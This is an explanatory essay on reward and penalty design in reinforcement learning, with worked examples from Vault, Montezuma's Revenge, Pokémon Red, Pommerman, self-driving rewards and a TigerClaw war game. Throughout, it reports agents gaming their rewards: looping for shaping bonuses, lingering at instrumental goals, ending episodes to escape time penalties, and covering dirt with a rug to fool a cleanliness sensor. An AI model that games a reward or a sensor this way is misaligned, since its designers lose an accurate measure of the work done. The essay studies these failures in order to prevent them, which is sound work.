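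To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The term γφ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every other term between the first state and the last. After T moves, all that remains is

γ^T·φ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero wherever the episode ends, the total bonus is −φ(s₀), where φ(s₀) is the potential at the starting state. The agent gets this same total whatever it does from that state, so the best policy without the bonus is still the best policy with it.

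For a loop of L moves that returns to s₀, the formula gives (γ^L − 1)·φ(s₀), which is zero without discounting and usually small when γ is close to 1. Single moves around the loop can still earn a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out, but the agent loses nearly all of it on other moves.

Suppose the player in Vault is three squares from the hostage, with no coins on the way, and γ is 0.99. A plain bonus gives 1 point for every step closer and nothing for a step back. The player can step forward and back all day and earn a point every two moves. For a potential-based bonus, let φ be minus the number of squares to the hostage: −3 at the start, then −2, −1 and 0. The bonuses are:

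- from three squares away to two: 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02
- from two squares away back to three: 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97
- from two squares away to one: 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01
- from one square away to the hostage: 0 + 1 = 1

Stepping forward and back now earns 1.02 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.06. The next table compares the two ways of playing, including the 5 points for the hostage.

| Behaviour | Return with no bonus | Return with the plain bonus | Return with the potential-based bonus |
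|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the hostage | 4.90 | 7.87 | 7.90 |
| Step forward and back for 200 moves | 0 | 43.52 | 2.60 |

The plain bonus makes pacing more than five times as valuable as the rescue. The potential adds exactly 3 points to the rescue and 2.60 to pacing. It would add 3 to both if the game had no time limit.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of bonus. Their agents had to cross a small grid to a goal through a single gap in a wall or a line of lava. With a plain bonus for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal, none of 20 agents learned either task, and nearly all ended up moving in loops. With no bonus, all ten agents learned the wall version. On that version, a bonus using the same distance in potential form gave nearly the same result as no bonus, so the distance itself did not cause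 the failure.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the game, potential-based bonuses are the only bonuses for moving between states that are sure to preserve the best policy. A designer who knows the game well may be able to use another kind safely, such as a bonus for collecting coins that don't reappear in a game with a generous time limit.

### Where the guarantee stops

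The potential has to be zero at the end of an episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each move subtracts the potential added by the move before. No move follows the final state, so any potential there stays in the agent's total and may change which policy is best.

In games where the agent can die, this rule can give it a bonus for the step that kills it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to −1 at the start and let it rise to 0 at the goal. Lava also ends the episode, so its potential has to be 0 as well. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best ordinary step earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying brings the same total bonus as reaching the goal, but without the reward for the goal itself. An agent that has just started training has not yet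 learned this. In the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 22.5% without a bonus.

A poorly chosen potential can also slow learning or bring no benefit. On the lava task, a potential based on straight-line distance often steered the agent toward the lava instead of the gap. Agents with this potential reached the goal in 61% of final tests, compared with 76% for agents with no bonus, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers measured distance along the shortest safe path instead, success rose to 93%. On the wall task, when the agents saw less of their surroundings, three of ten runs with this better potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten runs without a bonus succeeded. The researchers suspected that discounting left a small bonus for moving in a loop, so they shifted the potential to turn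 that bonus into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause is unknown.

The guarantee means that the best policy stays the same even if the potential is bad. It also holds if the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this to keep improving potentials that a model builds from images. A designer can therefore experiment with potentials without changing the goal, but this risks slowing learning.

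More seriously, a potential preserves the best policy for whatever reward the designer started with, including a bad one. If that reward is the *CoastRunners* score, adding a potential for progress around the course would leave circling in the lagoon ahead of finishing the race by the same margin. The designer would have to treat the points for targets as the shaping reward and put those into potential form. Leike and colleagues similarly trace the problem in their boat race to a reward for arrows that is not potential-based. On a circular track, a completed lap is also a loop, so a potential based only on the boat's position would give almost nothing for it, and the designer would still need a separate reward for finishing laps.

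Researchers have extended the idea to more complicated bonuses, especially curiosity rewards, which depend on everything the agent has seen so far. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several of these extensions on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that an agent hardly ever finds any without a curiosity bonus. One method takes back all the curiosity bonuses on the last move of the episode. Another takes each one back after a delay, and a third gradually reduces the bonuses to zero during training. None of them did better than the ordinary curiosity bonus, even though that bonus can change which policy is best and is known to make agents seek out danger in this game.

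Forbes and colleagues argue that these methods are stricter than they need to be, since it is enough for the best action without the bonus to remain the best action with it. The potential-based ones force the total bonus to be the same whichever action the agent takes. But if going left leads to 10 real points and going right to 6, a total bonus of 0 on the left and 3 on the right still leaves left ahead by 10 to 9. Their method, ADOPS, estimates the future real points and future bonuses for each action and changes the bonus only when it would reverse the agent's choice. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it outperformed the ordinary curiosity bonus. However, the proof concerns an ideal version that knows the true values, whereas a real agent must rely on estimates, which may be poor early in training.

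### Means treated as ends

Marklund and colleagues constructed an example in which even a small bonus for an intermediate step leads to the worst possible result. The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

1. The common state has a reward of 0. Choosing "move" takes the agent to the next state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is.
2. The instrumental goal, a means to an end, has a reward of −1. From here, "move" always leads to the final state, and "stay" lets the agent remain.
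3. The terminal goal, the end itself, has a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 points per 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest possible average.

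Suppose the designer gives 1 point for being at the means instead of −1, which is one twentieth of the reward for the end. An agent that stays there earns 1 point per step, while one that keeps moving earns 21 points per 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. The agent that maximises this proxy reward therefore stays at the means forever, and its average true reward is −1, the lowest possible. With M at 20, this happens whenever ε is below 1/19. If ε were 0.1, the agent could return to the end quickly enough that moving would still earn more.

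To describe such mistakes in general, Marklund and colleagues distinguish a state's reward from its value. The value, V*, measures how much reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it plays as well as possible, compared with the long-run average. Being at the means is unpleasant but valuable, because the end is only one step away. A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*,

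where r is the true reward, c is a positive number and k is any number. The constants only allow for a different scale or starting point. The degree of conflation, β, runs from just above 0 to 1. The table shows a proxy with β = 0.1, with values measured relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward, 90% reward and 10% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
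| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

Under this proxy, staying at the means earns 0.96 per step, compared with 0.21 for moving on, even though the proxy looks quite accurate and gives the end about twenty times as much reward as the means. In this example, once β exceeds about 0.061, the policy that maximises the proxy reward switches from the best possible behaviour to the worst.

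The main result, Theorem 1, extends this to any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, an agent that maximises the proxy has an average true reward of −1. The proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², though a much smaller M can be enough, as in the numbers above. The theorem applies only to this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in a promising but unrewarding state.

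The problem is how the value is used, not the information it contains. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that Ng and colleagues considered V* an especially good choice of potential. As a potential, V* gives the agent credit for reaching a promising state and takes the credit back if the agent leaves for a worse one, but as a reward, it gives the agent credit again for every step it stays.

### Rewards learned from human choices

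Instead of writing the reward themselves, designers often have people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's play and choose the better clip in each pair. A program then works out a reward that would explain their choices. Marklund and colleagues argue that this method tends to introduce the same error as hand-written bonuses, although it ought to avoid it.

The program is built on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Marklund and colleagues consider it more plausible that people also take into account how promising the situation is at the end of the clip. In Vault, for example, someone might prefer a clip in which the player reaches the square next to the hostage over one in which the player picks up a coin, even though the first clip contains no points. The program can fit this choice only by treating standing next to the hostage as rewarding in itself.

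Theorem 2 gives the exact result for clips that show a single move. If both clips start in the same state, they differ only in where they end, so people who judge by prospects are comparing the values of the two end states, but the program treats their choices as comparisons of rewards. With enough comparisons to link all the states, the reward it learns equals the value plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, an agent that maximises this learned reward stays at the means whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value. The result assumes that people judge clips by prospects, and Marklund and colleagues say that their strict definition of conflation probably will not hold exactly in practice.

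Marklund and colleagues point to two Atari games from a 2018 study that trained agents on rewards learned in this way. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They say that completing the level ends the game and all further reward, whereas the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, a suspect hides at a window, and the agent kept moving left and right underneath instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it jumped but missed. Marklund and colleagues think this was a different error, in which the learned reward also gave credit for almost catching the suspect.

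A hypothetical example outside games is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer. If the system learned its reward from human choices between therapy transcripts, that reward might include credit for each short success. A cured patient no longer needs therapy, so the system could earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise than by completing the treatment.

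### Removing one bonus at a time

Real training programs often combine several bonuses, so it is hard to tell which ones help. In 2025, researchers trained agents on the opening part of *Pokémon Red*, a game in which the player explores a large world, trains creatures and defeats gym leaders. They rewarded the agents for exploring, completing story events, raising their creatures' levels and healing them. They then removed or changed some of these rewards one at a time and counted how many of seven milestones the agents reached. The milestones include defeating Brock, the first gym leader, and, two milestones later, reaching Cerulean City.

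| Rewards | Milestones reached, out of 7 | Runs that beat Brock | Runs that reached Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 4.19 | 99% | 85% |
| No reward for levels | 4.60 | 95% | 79% |
| No reward for healing | 3.94 | 99% | 91% |
| Ten times the reward for exploring | 1.04 | 4% | 0% |
| No reward for exploring | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Human players reached all seven. The agents needed the reward for exploring, but it had to be the right size. Without it, they visited 35 different positions on average. With ten times as much reward for exploring, they visited 3,284 but hardly trained their creatures and almost never beat Brock. The differences between the other rows are harder to interpret because the researchers trained only about five agents for each version and results varied. Removing the reward for levels gave the highest average, but these agents usually ran away from wild creatures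 and caught fewer, which became a serious handicap later in the game.

The effect of the healing reward depended on the agent's starting creature. The agents in the table began with Squirtle and mostly used healing sensibly. Agents that began with Bulbasaur found a loop. Bulbasaur and a wild Zubat can each drain health from the other, so the two could fight almost endlessly while the agent collected healing rewards. These agents healed about 399 times on average and never reached Cerulean City. Without the healing reward, agents that began with Bulbasaur healed about nine times, and 26% of runs reached the city.

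When the researchers let the agents choose their own starting creature, the agents consistently picked Charmander, although Squirtle is the most effective of the three against Brock. Picking a creature triggers an immediate reward, and Charmander was one or two moves closer than the others. The fight against Brock came more than 3,000 steps later on average. At the discount factor of 0.997, a reward that far away counts for about 0.01% of its full value, so getting the first reward even one move sooner mattered more than the outcome of the fight.

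None of the agents got past the small tree that blocks the way to the third gym. To remove it, a player must get a special item, teach one of the creatures a move called Cut and use that move in front of the tree. The researchers thought the agents would need another reward for learning Cut, and warned that each refinement of the rewards could create another loophole.

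## Penalties for traps, damage and lost time

Designers also take points away for hitting a trap, getting hurt or using up time. An agent can learn to escape these penalties in ways the designer did not expect, such as ending the game. Penalties still look safer than bonuses in one respect, because no agent will go round in circles to collect them.

### When it pays to end the game

ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* recounts an experiment that became famous on the Chinese internet. Researchers built a game in which a wolf hunts sheep. The wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, which killed it, and lost 0.1 for every second it took. Over 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves got worse at catching sheep and learned to run into the rock. A failed chase that lasts longer than ten seconds costs more than the rock does. (One commenter wrote that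 this explained why so many young people are no longer willing to work hard.)

Suppose the game lasts 50 seconds and a chase takes all of them, whether or not it succeeds. If the wolf catches a sheep with probability p, chasing returns 10p − 5 on average, and running into the rock at once returns −1. Chasing is better only if

10p − 5 > −1, or p > 0.4.

A wolf that succeeds in one chase out of four loses 2.5 points per game by trying, so it does better at the rock. The threshold is lower if successful chases end sooner, falling to 32% if they take 25 seconds on average.

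A skilled wolf that always caught a sheep within 20 seconds would score at least 8, far more than −1. If such a wolf is possible, the point scheme is deceptive, but the best-scoring play is still the one the designers wanted. The actual game seems to have been like this. One of the designers, known as Sdust, blamed too little training, and with more training the wolf did learn to catch sheep. It could easily have failed to learn, because a wolf that dies in the first second gets no practice at hunting. If the sheep were so fast that even the best wolf caught one in only 30% of such chases, hitting the rock would be the best play and more training would not help.

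The designers could have removed the incentive to hit the rock by making the penalty for hitting it larger than the time penalty for a whole game, which is 5 points here. With a rock penalty of 6 points, a wolf that chases until time runs out and catches nothing still scores higher than one that hits the rock. They could also have kept deducting the time penalty for the remaining seconds after a wolf died.

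Penalties can also make an agent stall. The robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) received its reward for reaching a target only at the end of the episode. Until then it received penalties for things like strain on its joints, and these were larger when it walked. Because of discounting, it learned to wait until the last moment and then run. Suppose walking incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step, the trip takes 20 steps and the episode lasts 100. With γ at 0.99, the discounted penalties total 1.82 if the robot walks immediately, but only 0.81 if it walks in the last 20 steps. The reward at the end is the same in both cases, so waiting gives a higher return. The researchers dealt with this by adding a penalty for stalling.

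### Adding a constant to every reward

It seems harmless to add the same number to every reward, since every option gains equally. This is true if every episode has the same length. Adding c to each of T rewards turns a return of G into

G + c·T,

or, with discounting, G + c·(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). If T is the same for every policy, every return moves by the same amount and the ranking stays as it was. But if the agent can end the episode, T depends on what the agent does, and longer episodes gain more from a positive c.

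In the wolf's game, a wolf that chases for 50 seconds receives the constant 50 times, while one that hits the rock in the first second receives it once. The table shows how much this matters, assuming one reward per second.

| Constant added to each reward | Resulting time reward per second | Chance of a catch above which chasing is better |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 89% |
| 0 | −0.1 | 40% |
| +0.05 | −0.05 | 15.5% |
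| +0.1 | 0 | Any chance |

A larger constant causes the opposite problem. If the designers add 0.2, the wolf earns 0.1 for every second it stays alive. Assuming a catch ends the game, a wolf that could catch a sheep after ten seconds would score 11 by doing so and 15 by waiting until the last second.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, and show that this is equivalent to staying forever in a state with a reward of 0. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they are all negative, the agent takes such an action whenever it can, because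 death still has a reward of 0 and is now the best outcome instead of the worst. The wolf was not an ideal agent, but a small time penalty and its own clumsiness were enough to produce the same behaviour.

The problem is harder to notice when a program learns the reward. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small tests for such programs, includes a pair of games made to expose it. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one game and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep moving in the first game and end the episode in the second. Many programs that learn from demonstrations wrongly treat the end of an episode as worth zero, whatever the scale of their learned rewards. If those rewards are all positive, the agent prolongs every episode, which makes it look better than it is on a task where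 survival is the aim.

Rewards learned from human choices have the same weakness. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that adding a constant to the learned rewards does not change how well they account for people's choices, so the choices can't be used to determine whether ending an episode is desirable. The paper fixes the constant by treating a finished episode as continuing forever in its final state with a reward of 0, and including those extra steps in the training data. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends treating the value of the final state as a setting to adjust. The designer lowers it if the other rewards are positive, to keep the agent from ending the episode, and raises it if they are negative, to get the agent to finish.

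Ending episodes early can be useful, even though never doing so would avoid these problems. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examined a simulated humanoid that was learning to walk. Ending the episode as soon as any part of the body other than the feet touched the ground removed many of the mediocre solutions in which the search could get stuck. A designer who does this and also penalizes effort needs to make the penalty for falling larger than the effort penalties the agent would avoid by falling.

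### Avoiding more than the harm

A penalty signals that something went wrong, but the agent still has to learn what. If it then avoids too wide a range of actions, it gives up useful ones along with the harmful ones.

Mukherji, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning*, trained agents on a war game on an eight-by-eight grid with mountains as obstacles. A team wins by reaching the enemy's base or eliminating all its opponents, and each player has three bullets. The final point scheme was:

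- 250 points for a win and −250 for a loss
- 400 for shooting an opponent and −200 for getting shot
- −2 for each valid action
- −10 for an invalid action, such as firing without ammunition
- −200 for an unsafe or illegal action, such as trying to walk into a mountain

At first the penalty for getting shot was 400. The program's log of its reasoning showed that the agent was learning to hide behind mountains instead of trying to win. Halving the penalty produced a policy the researchers call more balanced.

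A rough calculation shows why halving it could matter so much. Suppose there is one player on each side, a single hit decides the game, and an agent that hides eventually loses its base. Hiding then returns −250. An agent that fights and wins gets 400 + 250 = 650, and one that fights and loses gets −250 minus the penalty P. If it wins a fight with probability q, fighting is better when

q > P/(900 + P).

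This gives 31% for a penalty of 400 and 18% for 200. An agent that wins a quarter of its fights should therefore hide when the penalty is 400 and fight when it is 200. As with the wolf, the better choice depends on the agent's current skill, so a penalty that would suit an expert can keep a beginner from ever becoming an expert. The paper gives no win rates for the two versions, so it is hard to say how much the change helped.

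The penalty for firing an empty gun was also higher at first, and the agent stopped shooting altogether. Mukherji and colleagues don't explain why, but the observations they describe suggest a reason. The agent sees the positions of both players, the number of enemy bullets in the air and the position of the nearest bullet, but not how many bullets it has left. Without memory, it can't tell whether its gun is loaded, so any penalty for empty shots lowers the value of shooting in general. Suppose half its attempts are empty and a real shot hits one time in five, for 400 points. An attempt then earns 40 points on average, minus half the penalty. With a penalty of 10, shooting is well worth it, but with a penalty above 80, it loses points on average. Showing the agent its ammunition might have worked better than lowering the penalty.

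A drop in reward can act as a penalty that the designer never set. Whidden's *Pokémon Red* agent received a reward based on the total level of the creatures in its party. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent used a computer in a Pokémon Center to deposit a few of its creatures, which lowered the party's total level and therefore the reward. After that the agent avoided Pokémon Centers, where players also heal their creatures, until Whidden changed the reward.

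Credit assignment explains this avoidance more plainly than GamesRadar's comparison to trauma. The loss came at the end of a series of moves that included walking to the building and going inside, and the algorithm made all of them less likely, even though only the deposit caused the loss. Healing would probably have helped the agent win fights and gain levels, so avoiding the building was a poor way to maximise even the reward it had. The account is a journalist's summary of Whidden's own video, though, and doesn't include counts of how often the agent visited before and after the deposit.

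### Bombs that kill the player who places them

Researchers have studied over-avoidance most carefully in Pommerman, a game based on *Bomberman*. Four players start in the corners of a board and must use bombs to clear paths through wooden walls and to kill opponents. A bomb explodes ten steps after a player places it, killing anyone in reach, including its owner. *Pommerman* (2018), which introduced the game as a test for learning agents, notes that placing bombs is closely associated with losing, even though a player must do it well to win. Standard learning algorithms failed to play successfully against the simple hand-written program that comes with the game. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that agents commonly learn never to place bombs.

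Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how likely an untrained agent is to die from its own bomb. An agent that places one at the start of a typical game and then moves at random has about a 40% chance of dying in the explosion. In the middle of an empty board, the chance is 16%. In the worst case, a long corridor, only one of the 5⁹ possible sequences of moves (about two million) is safe. If an agent needs eight bombs to reach its opponents and survives each with probability 0.6, it survives all of them 1.7% of the time.

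The researchers also gave small bonuses, including 0.01 for blasting a piece of wood. Losing the game subtracts 1 point. In a free-for-all, a beginner therefore loses 0.4 points on average when its bomb explodes, and gains perhaps a few hundredths. The reward for a win is also 1, but it comes much later. At the researchers' discount factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.003% of its value. An agent that never places a bomb can also win sometimes, because its opponents blow themselves up. It is therefore not surprising that agents give up bombs before they learn to escape them.

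To test this explanation, Gao and colleagues wrote a filter that removes moves certain to lead to death from the agent's choices. They then trained agents with and without the filter against opponents that never moved, using the same algorithm and rewards. The agents without it had not won once after 5,000 rounds of 80 games each, which took five days, while those with it learned the task. The agents with the filter went on to win about 42% of free-for-all games against three copies of the hand-written program, where an equally strong player would win about 25%. This is strong evidence that the early deaths prevented learning, since the bombs' usefulness and the penalty for losing had not changed.

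Agents that avoid bombs can sometimes still learn useful tactics. *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (2018) reports that an agent that had not learned to bomb wooden walls early in training could still learn to kick an opponent's bomb or lure the opponent into the blast.

### What a crash costs

The agent adds its rewards and penalties together, so if the penalty for harm is too small, a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh it.

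Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out the price of a crash in published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail, usually with help from the original researchers. Nine of the ten gave enough information for the calculation. It begins with three possible drives:

1. The car reaches its destination.
2. The car stays parked.
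3. The car drives well until it crashes halfway.

Almost anyone would rank staying parked above crashing, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

For the other two, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk the reward would accept. Write G for the return of each drive, without discounting. If the car completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, driving and staying parked are equally good when

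G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

For every crash there are then p/(1 − p) successful trips plus half of a failed one. Multiplying by the length of a trip gives the distance per crash:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of trip.

A car that crashes less often than this earns more by driving, and the reward will approve of it. (The 40% in the wolf's game is the same kind of threshold.)

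Consider a simple reward that gives 1 point per kilometre, with a trip of ten kilometres.

| Penalty for a crash | Return, crash halfway | Return, completed trip | Distance per crash at which driving equals parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 4 km |
| 20 | −15 | 10 | 20 km |
| 100 | −95 | 10 | 100 km |
| 1,000,000 | −999,995 | 10 | 1,000,000 km |

When a car earns a reward of 1 per kilometre, the crash penalty equals the number of kilometres of driving that make up for one crash. A penalty of 100 therefore permits a crash every 100 kilometres, though it may look severe next to a reward of 1. With a penalty of 4, even a car that crashes halfway through every trip should keep driving.

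Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that, even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car's driving would count as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, so real-world standards do not apply to it. The estimates also don't measure how the trained cars drove, which depends on what each car learned.

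A possible objection is that a much larger penalty would teach the car not to move. A beginner that crashes every few kilometres would score best by staying parked, so it would stop practising. The shooting game had the same problem. Researchers who lower a penalty until the agent starts trying may end up with one that suits a beginner. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

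Knox and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. A designer can start with a car that already drives fairly well, or keep the strict penalty in the true reward but begin training with a smaller one, raising it gradually to its full value as the car improves. The final objective then reflects the risk people would accept.

### Limits instead of prices

A constraint is a limit that no amount of reward can buy off. If J(π) is the average return of policy π and C(π) its average amount of harm, a penalty asks the agent to maximise

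J(π) − λ·C(π),

where λ (lambda) is the price per unit of harm. A constraint asks it to maximise J(π) among the policies for which C(π) ≤ d, where d is the most harm the designer will allow.

A penalty and a limit behave differently when the rest of the reward changes. If the designer of the simple driving reward doubles the points per kilometre, a penalty of 100 permits a crash every 50 kilometres instead of every 100. A limit of one crash per million kilometres stays the same. In practice, programs often enforce a limit through a penalty whose weight, λ, they adjust during training, raising it while the harm exceeds d. If λ stays fixed, the result is an ordinary penalty.

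A limit on average harm still allows some harm. A designer who wants to rule out an action completely can block it, as Gao and colleagues did with fatal moves in Pommerman. Mukherji and colleagues took 200 points from the agent for trying to move into mountains, and because a penalty can't guarantee that the agent will avoid a move, they also blocked the move in the game's rules.

Constraints also have drawbacks. The program has to identify harmful moves in advance, and in Pommerman it can do this exactly only if the whole board is visible and the bombs and opponents stay still. When the view is limited, Gao and colleagues' program treats the unseen parts as walls, which may be wrong. A strict limit can also cause as much avoidance as a large penalty. For example, if all driving carries some risk of a crash, a car can guarantee that it never crashes only by staying parked.

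### Penalising known exploits

Constraints and penalties can also target specification gaming. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this in a small game. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four units of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The designer wants the dirt in the bin, but the reward comes from a sensor that counts squares that look clean, including those covered by a rug and those whose dirt the robot is still carrying.

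An agent trained on the sensor's readings for 500 episodes disposed of none of the four units of dirt and covered two of them instead. Covering dirt takes one action, rather than the whole trip needed to dispose of it.

Osei then added a cost of 1 for each unit of dirt the robot covers and for a unit it is still carrying when the episode ends. The training reward subtracted twice this cost, so λ was 2. The next table shows what each unit contributes, without discounting.

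| What happens to the dirt | Sensor reward | Cost | Real disposals | Sensor reward − 2 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Picked up but never delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the sensor reward equals real disposals plus cost. Since these are the only things that can happen to dirt in this game, the same holds for any complete episode:

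proxy = true + cost.

The second agent picked up three of the four units, disposed of two and covered none. It did not deliver the third, so its cost was not zero, although the paper describes the final policy as never picking up a unit without delivering it.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the agent's real performance fell back towards that of the first agent. This suggests that the penalty alone did not teach the robot to deliver dirt. The penalty could discourage covering, but the robot still had to discover the long sequence of moves that earned points by delivering dirt. The study used a single layout, so luck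 may also have contributed.

Discounting weakens the penalty as well. The robot gets its point for picking up dirt immediately, but the penalty for not delivering it comes only at the end. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 counts for less than 1 if it is at least 14 steps away. The robot therefore increases its return by picking up dirt early in a 40-step episode, even if it never delivers it, although this scores −1 in the table. Delivering the dirt is still better, since the robot can then pick up more.

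Osei calls the method constrained, but the experiment used a fixed penalty rather than a limit. Osei proved that if the program kept the robot from incurring a total penalty above K, the number of real disposals in every episode would be at least the sensor reward minus K. Osei did not train an agent that way. The guarantee would not make the robot work, because a robot that does nothing has a sensor reward of 0 and satisfies any limit. Enforcing the limit would also take some care, because the program can remove the option of covering dirt but can detect a failure to deliver a unit only when the episode is over.

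A more basic problem is that someone had to know the exploits first. Osei could list them because the game contained only two. Suppose the robot could also push dirt behind the bin, where the sensor can't see it. The sensor reward would then equal disposals plus cost plus the units behind the bin, and each hidden unit would earn a point with no penalty, even if the listed costs were limited. And even with only the original two exploits, a designer who can measure both the sensor reward and the cost can subtract the cost from the reward to get the number of real disposals, and could have rewarded those from the start.

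Designers often discover exploits by watching a trained agent, and it makes sense to penalise the ones they find. This works best when there are few ways to cheat or when watching for them takes less effort than checking the result. It is less necessary when the designer can measure the harm itself. A collision sensor registers a crash whatever caused it, and Gao and colleagues' program could work out from the rules of Pommerman which mistakes lead to death, so it did not need a list of them. Knox and colleagues similarly advise designers to measure outcomes instead of rewarding particular ways of achieving them. For the cleaning robot, this would mean counting the dirt that arrives in the bin, although a robot able to take dirt out again could then deliver the same dirt many times.

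## Sacrifice, rescue and destruction: what a sum of points says about losses

In the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, a certain number of kilometres driven offset a crash, although nobody had chosen that number deliberately. Any score that adds points for gains and subtracts them for losses sets such an exchange rate. If a war game awards *a* points for each enemy unit destroyed and deducts *b* for each friendly unit lost, then destroying b/a enemy units offsets the loss of one friendly unit. This is true even if the designer chose *a* and *b* only because they were round numbers.

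### The price of a unit in TigerClaw

Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, trained agents to command a small force in TigerClaw, a scenario that US Army researchers built inside *StarCraft II*. The force has to cross a dry riverbed, defeat the enemy and take control of certain places. The point scheme is:

- 10 points for crossing the riverbed, and −10 for retreating back across it
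- 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed
- −10 points for each friendly unit lost

Suppose a force gets across, destroys two enemy units and loses three of its own. If the crossing counts once, the score is 10 + 20 − 30 = 0, the same as for a force that never leaves camp. Few commanders would consider these outcomes equal. Some would accept the losses because the crossing opens the way to the objective, and others would call the attack a disaster.

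Small differences in a scheme's wording change how much a loss lowers the score. *COA-GPT* (2024) uses the same scenario but awards 10 points for each unit that crosses. A unit that crosses and then dies contributes 0, the same as one that stayed behind, so sending it to its death doesn't lower the score. If it destroys one enemy first, the score rises by 10.

Waytowich and colleagues report average losses for a human player and four trained agents. Two of the agents learned through a curriculum that started near the end of a battle the human had played and moved back towards the beginning as they improved. The last column below shows the score that the point scheme gives for the average losses, with one crossing.

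| Commander | Friendly units lost | Enemy units destroyed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.80 | 17.00 | 152 |
| Curriculum, sees a map image | 2.94 | 13.17 | 112 |
| Curriculum, sees a list of numbers | 10.66 | 13.08 | 34 |
| Ordinary training, sees a map image | 13.57 | 15.02 | 25 |
| Ordinary training, sees a list of numbers | 11.22 | 12.33 | 21 |

*COA-GPT* puts the friendly force at 16 units, so the agent in the fourth row lost about 85% of its army. A force that crossed, destroyed one or two enemy units and lost none of its own would have scored about the same.

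A small change in the penalty for losing a friendly unit can change which plan scores higher. Suppose a bold plan crosses, destroys 15 enemy units and loses 10 friendly ones, while a careful plan crosses, destroys 5 and loses 1. If each friendly unit lost subtracts 10 points, the bold plan wins by 60 to 50. If each subtracts 12, the careful plan wins by 48 to 40.

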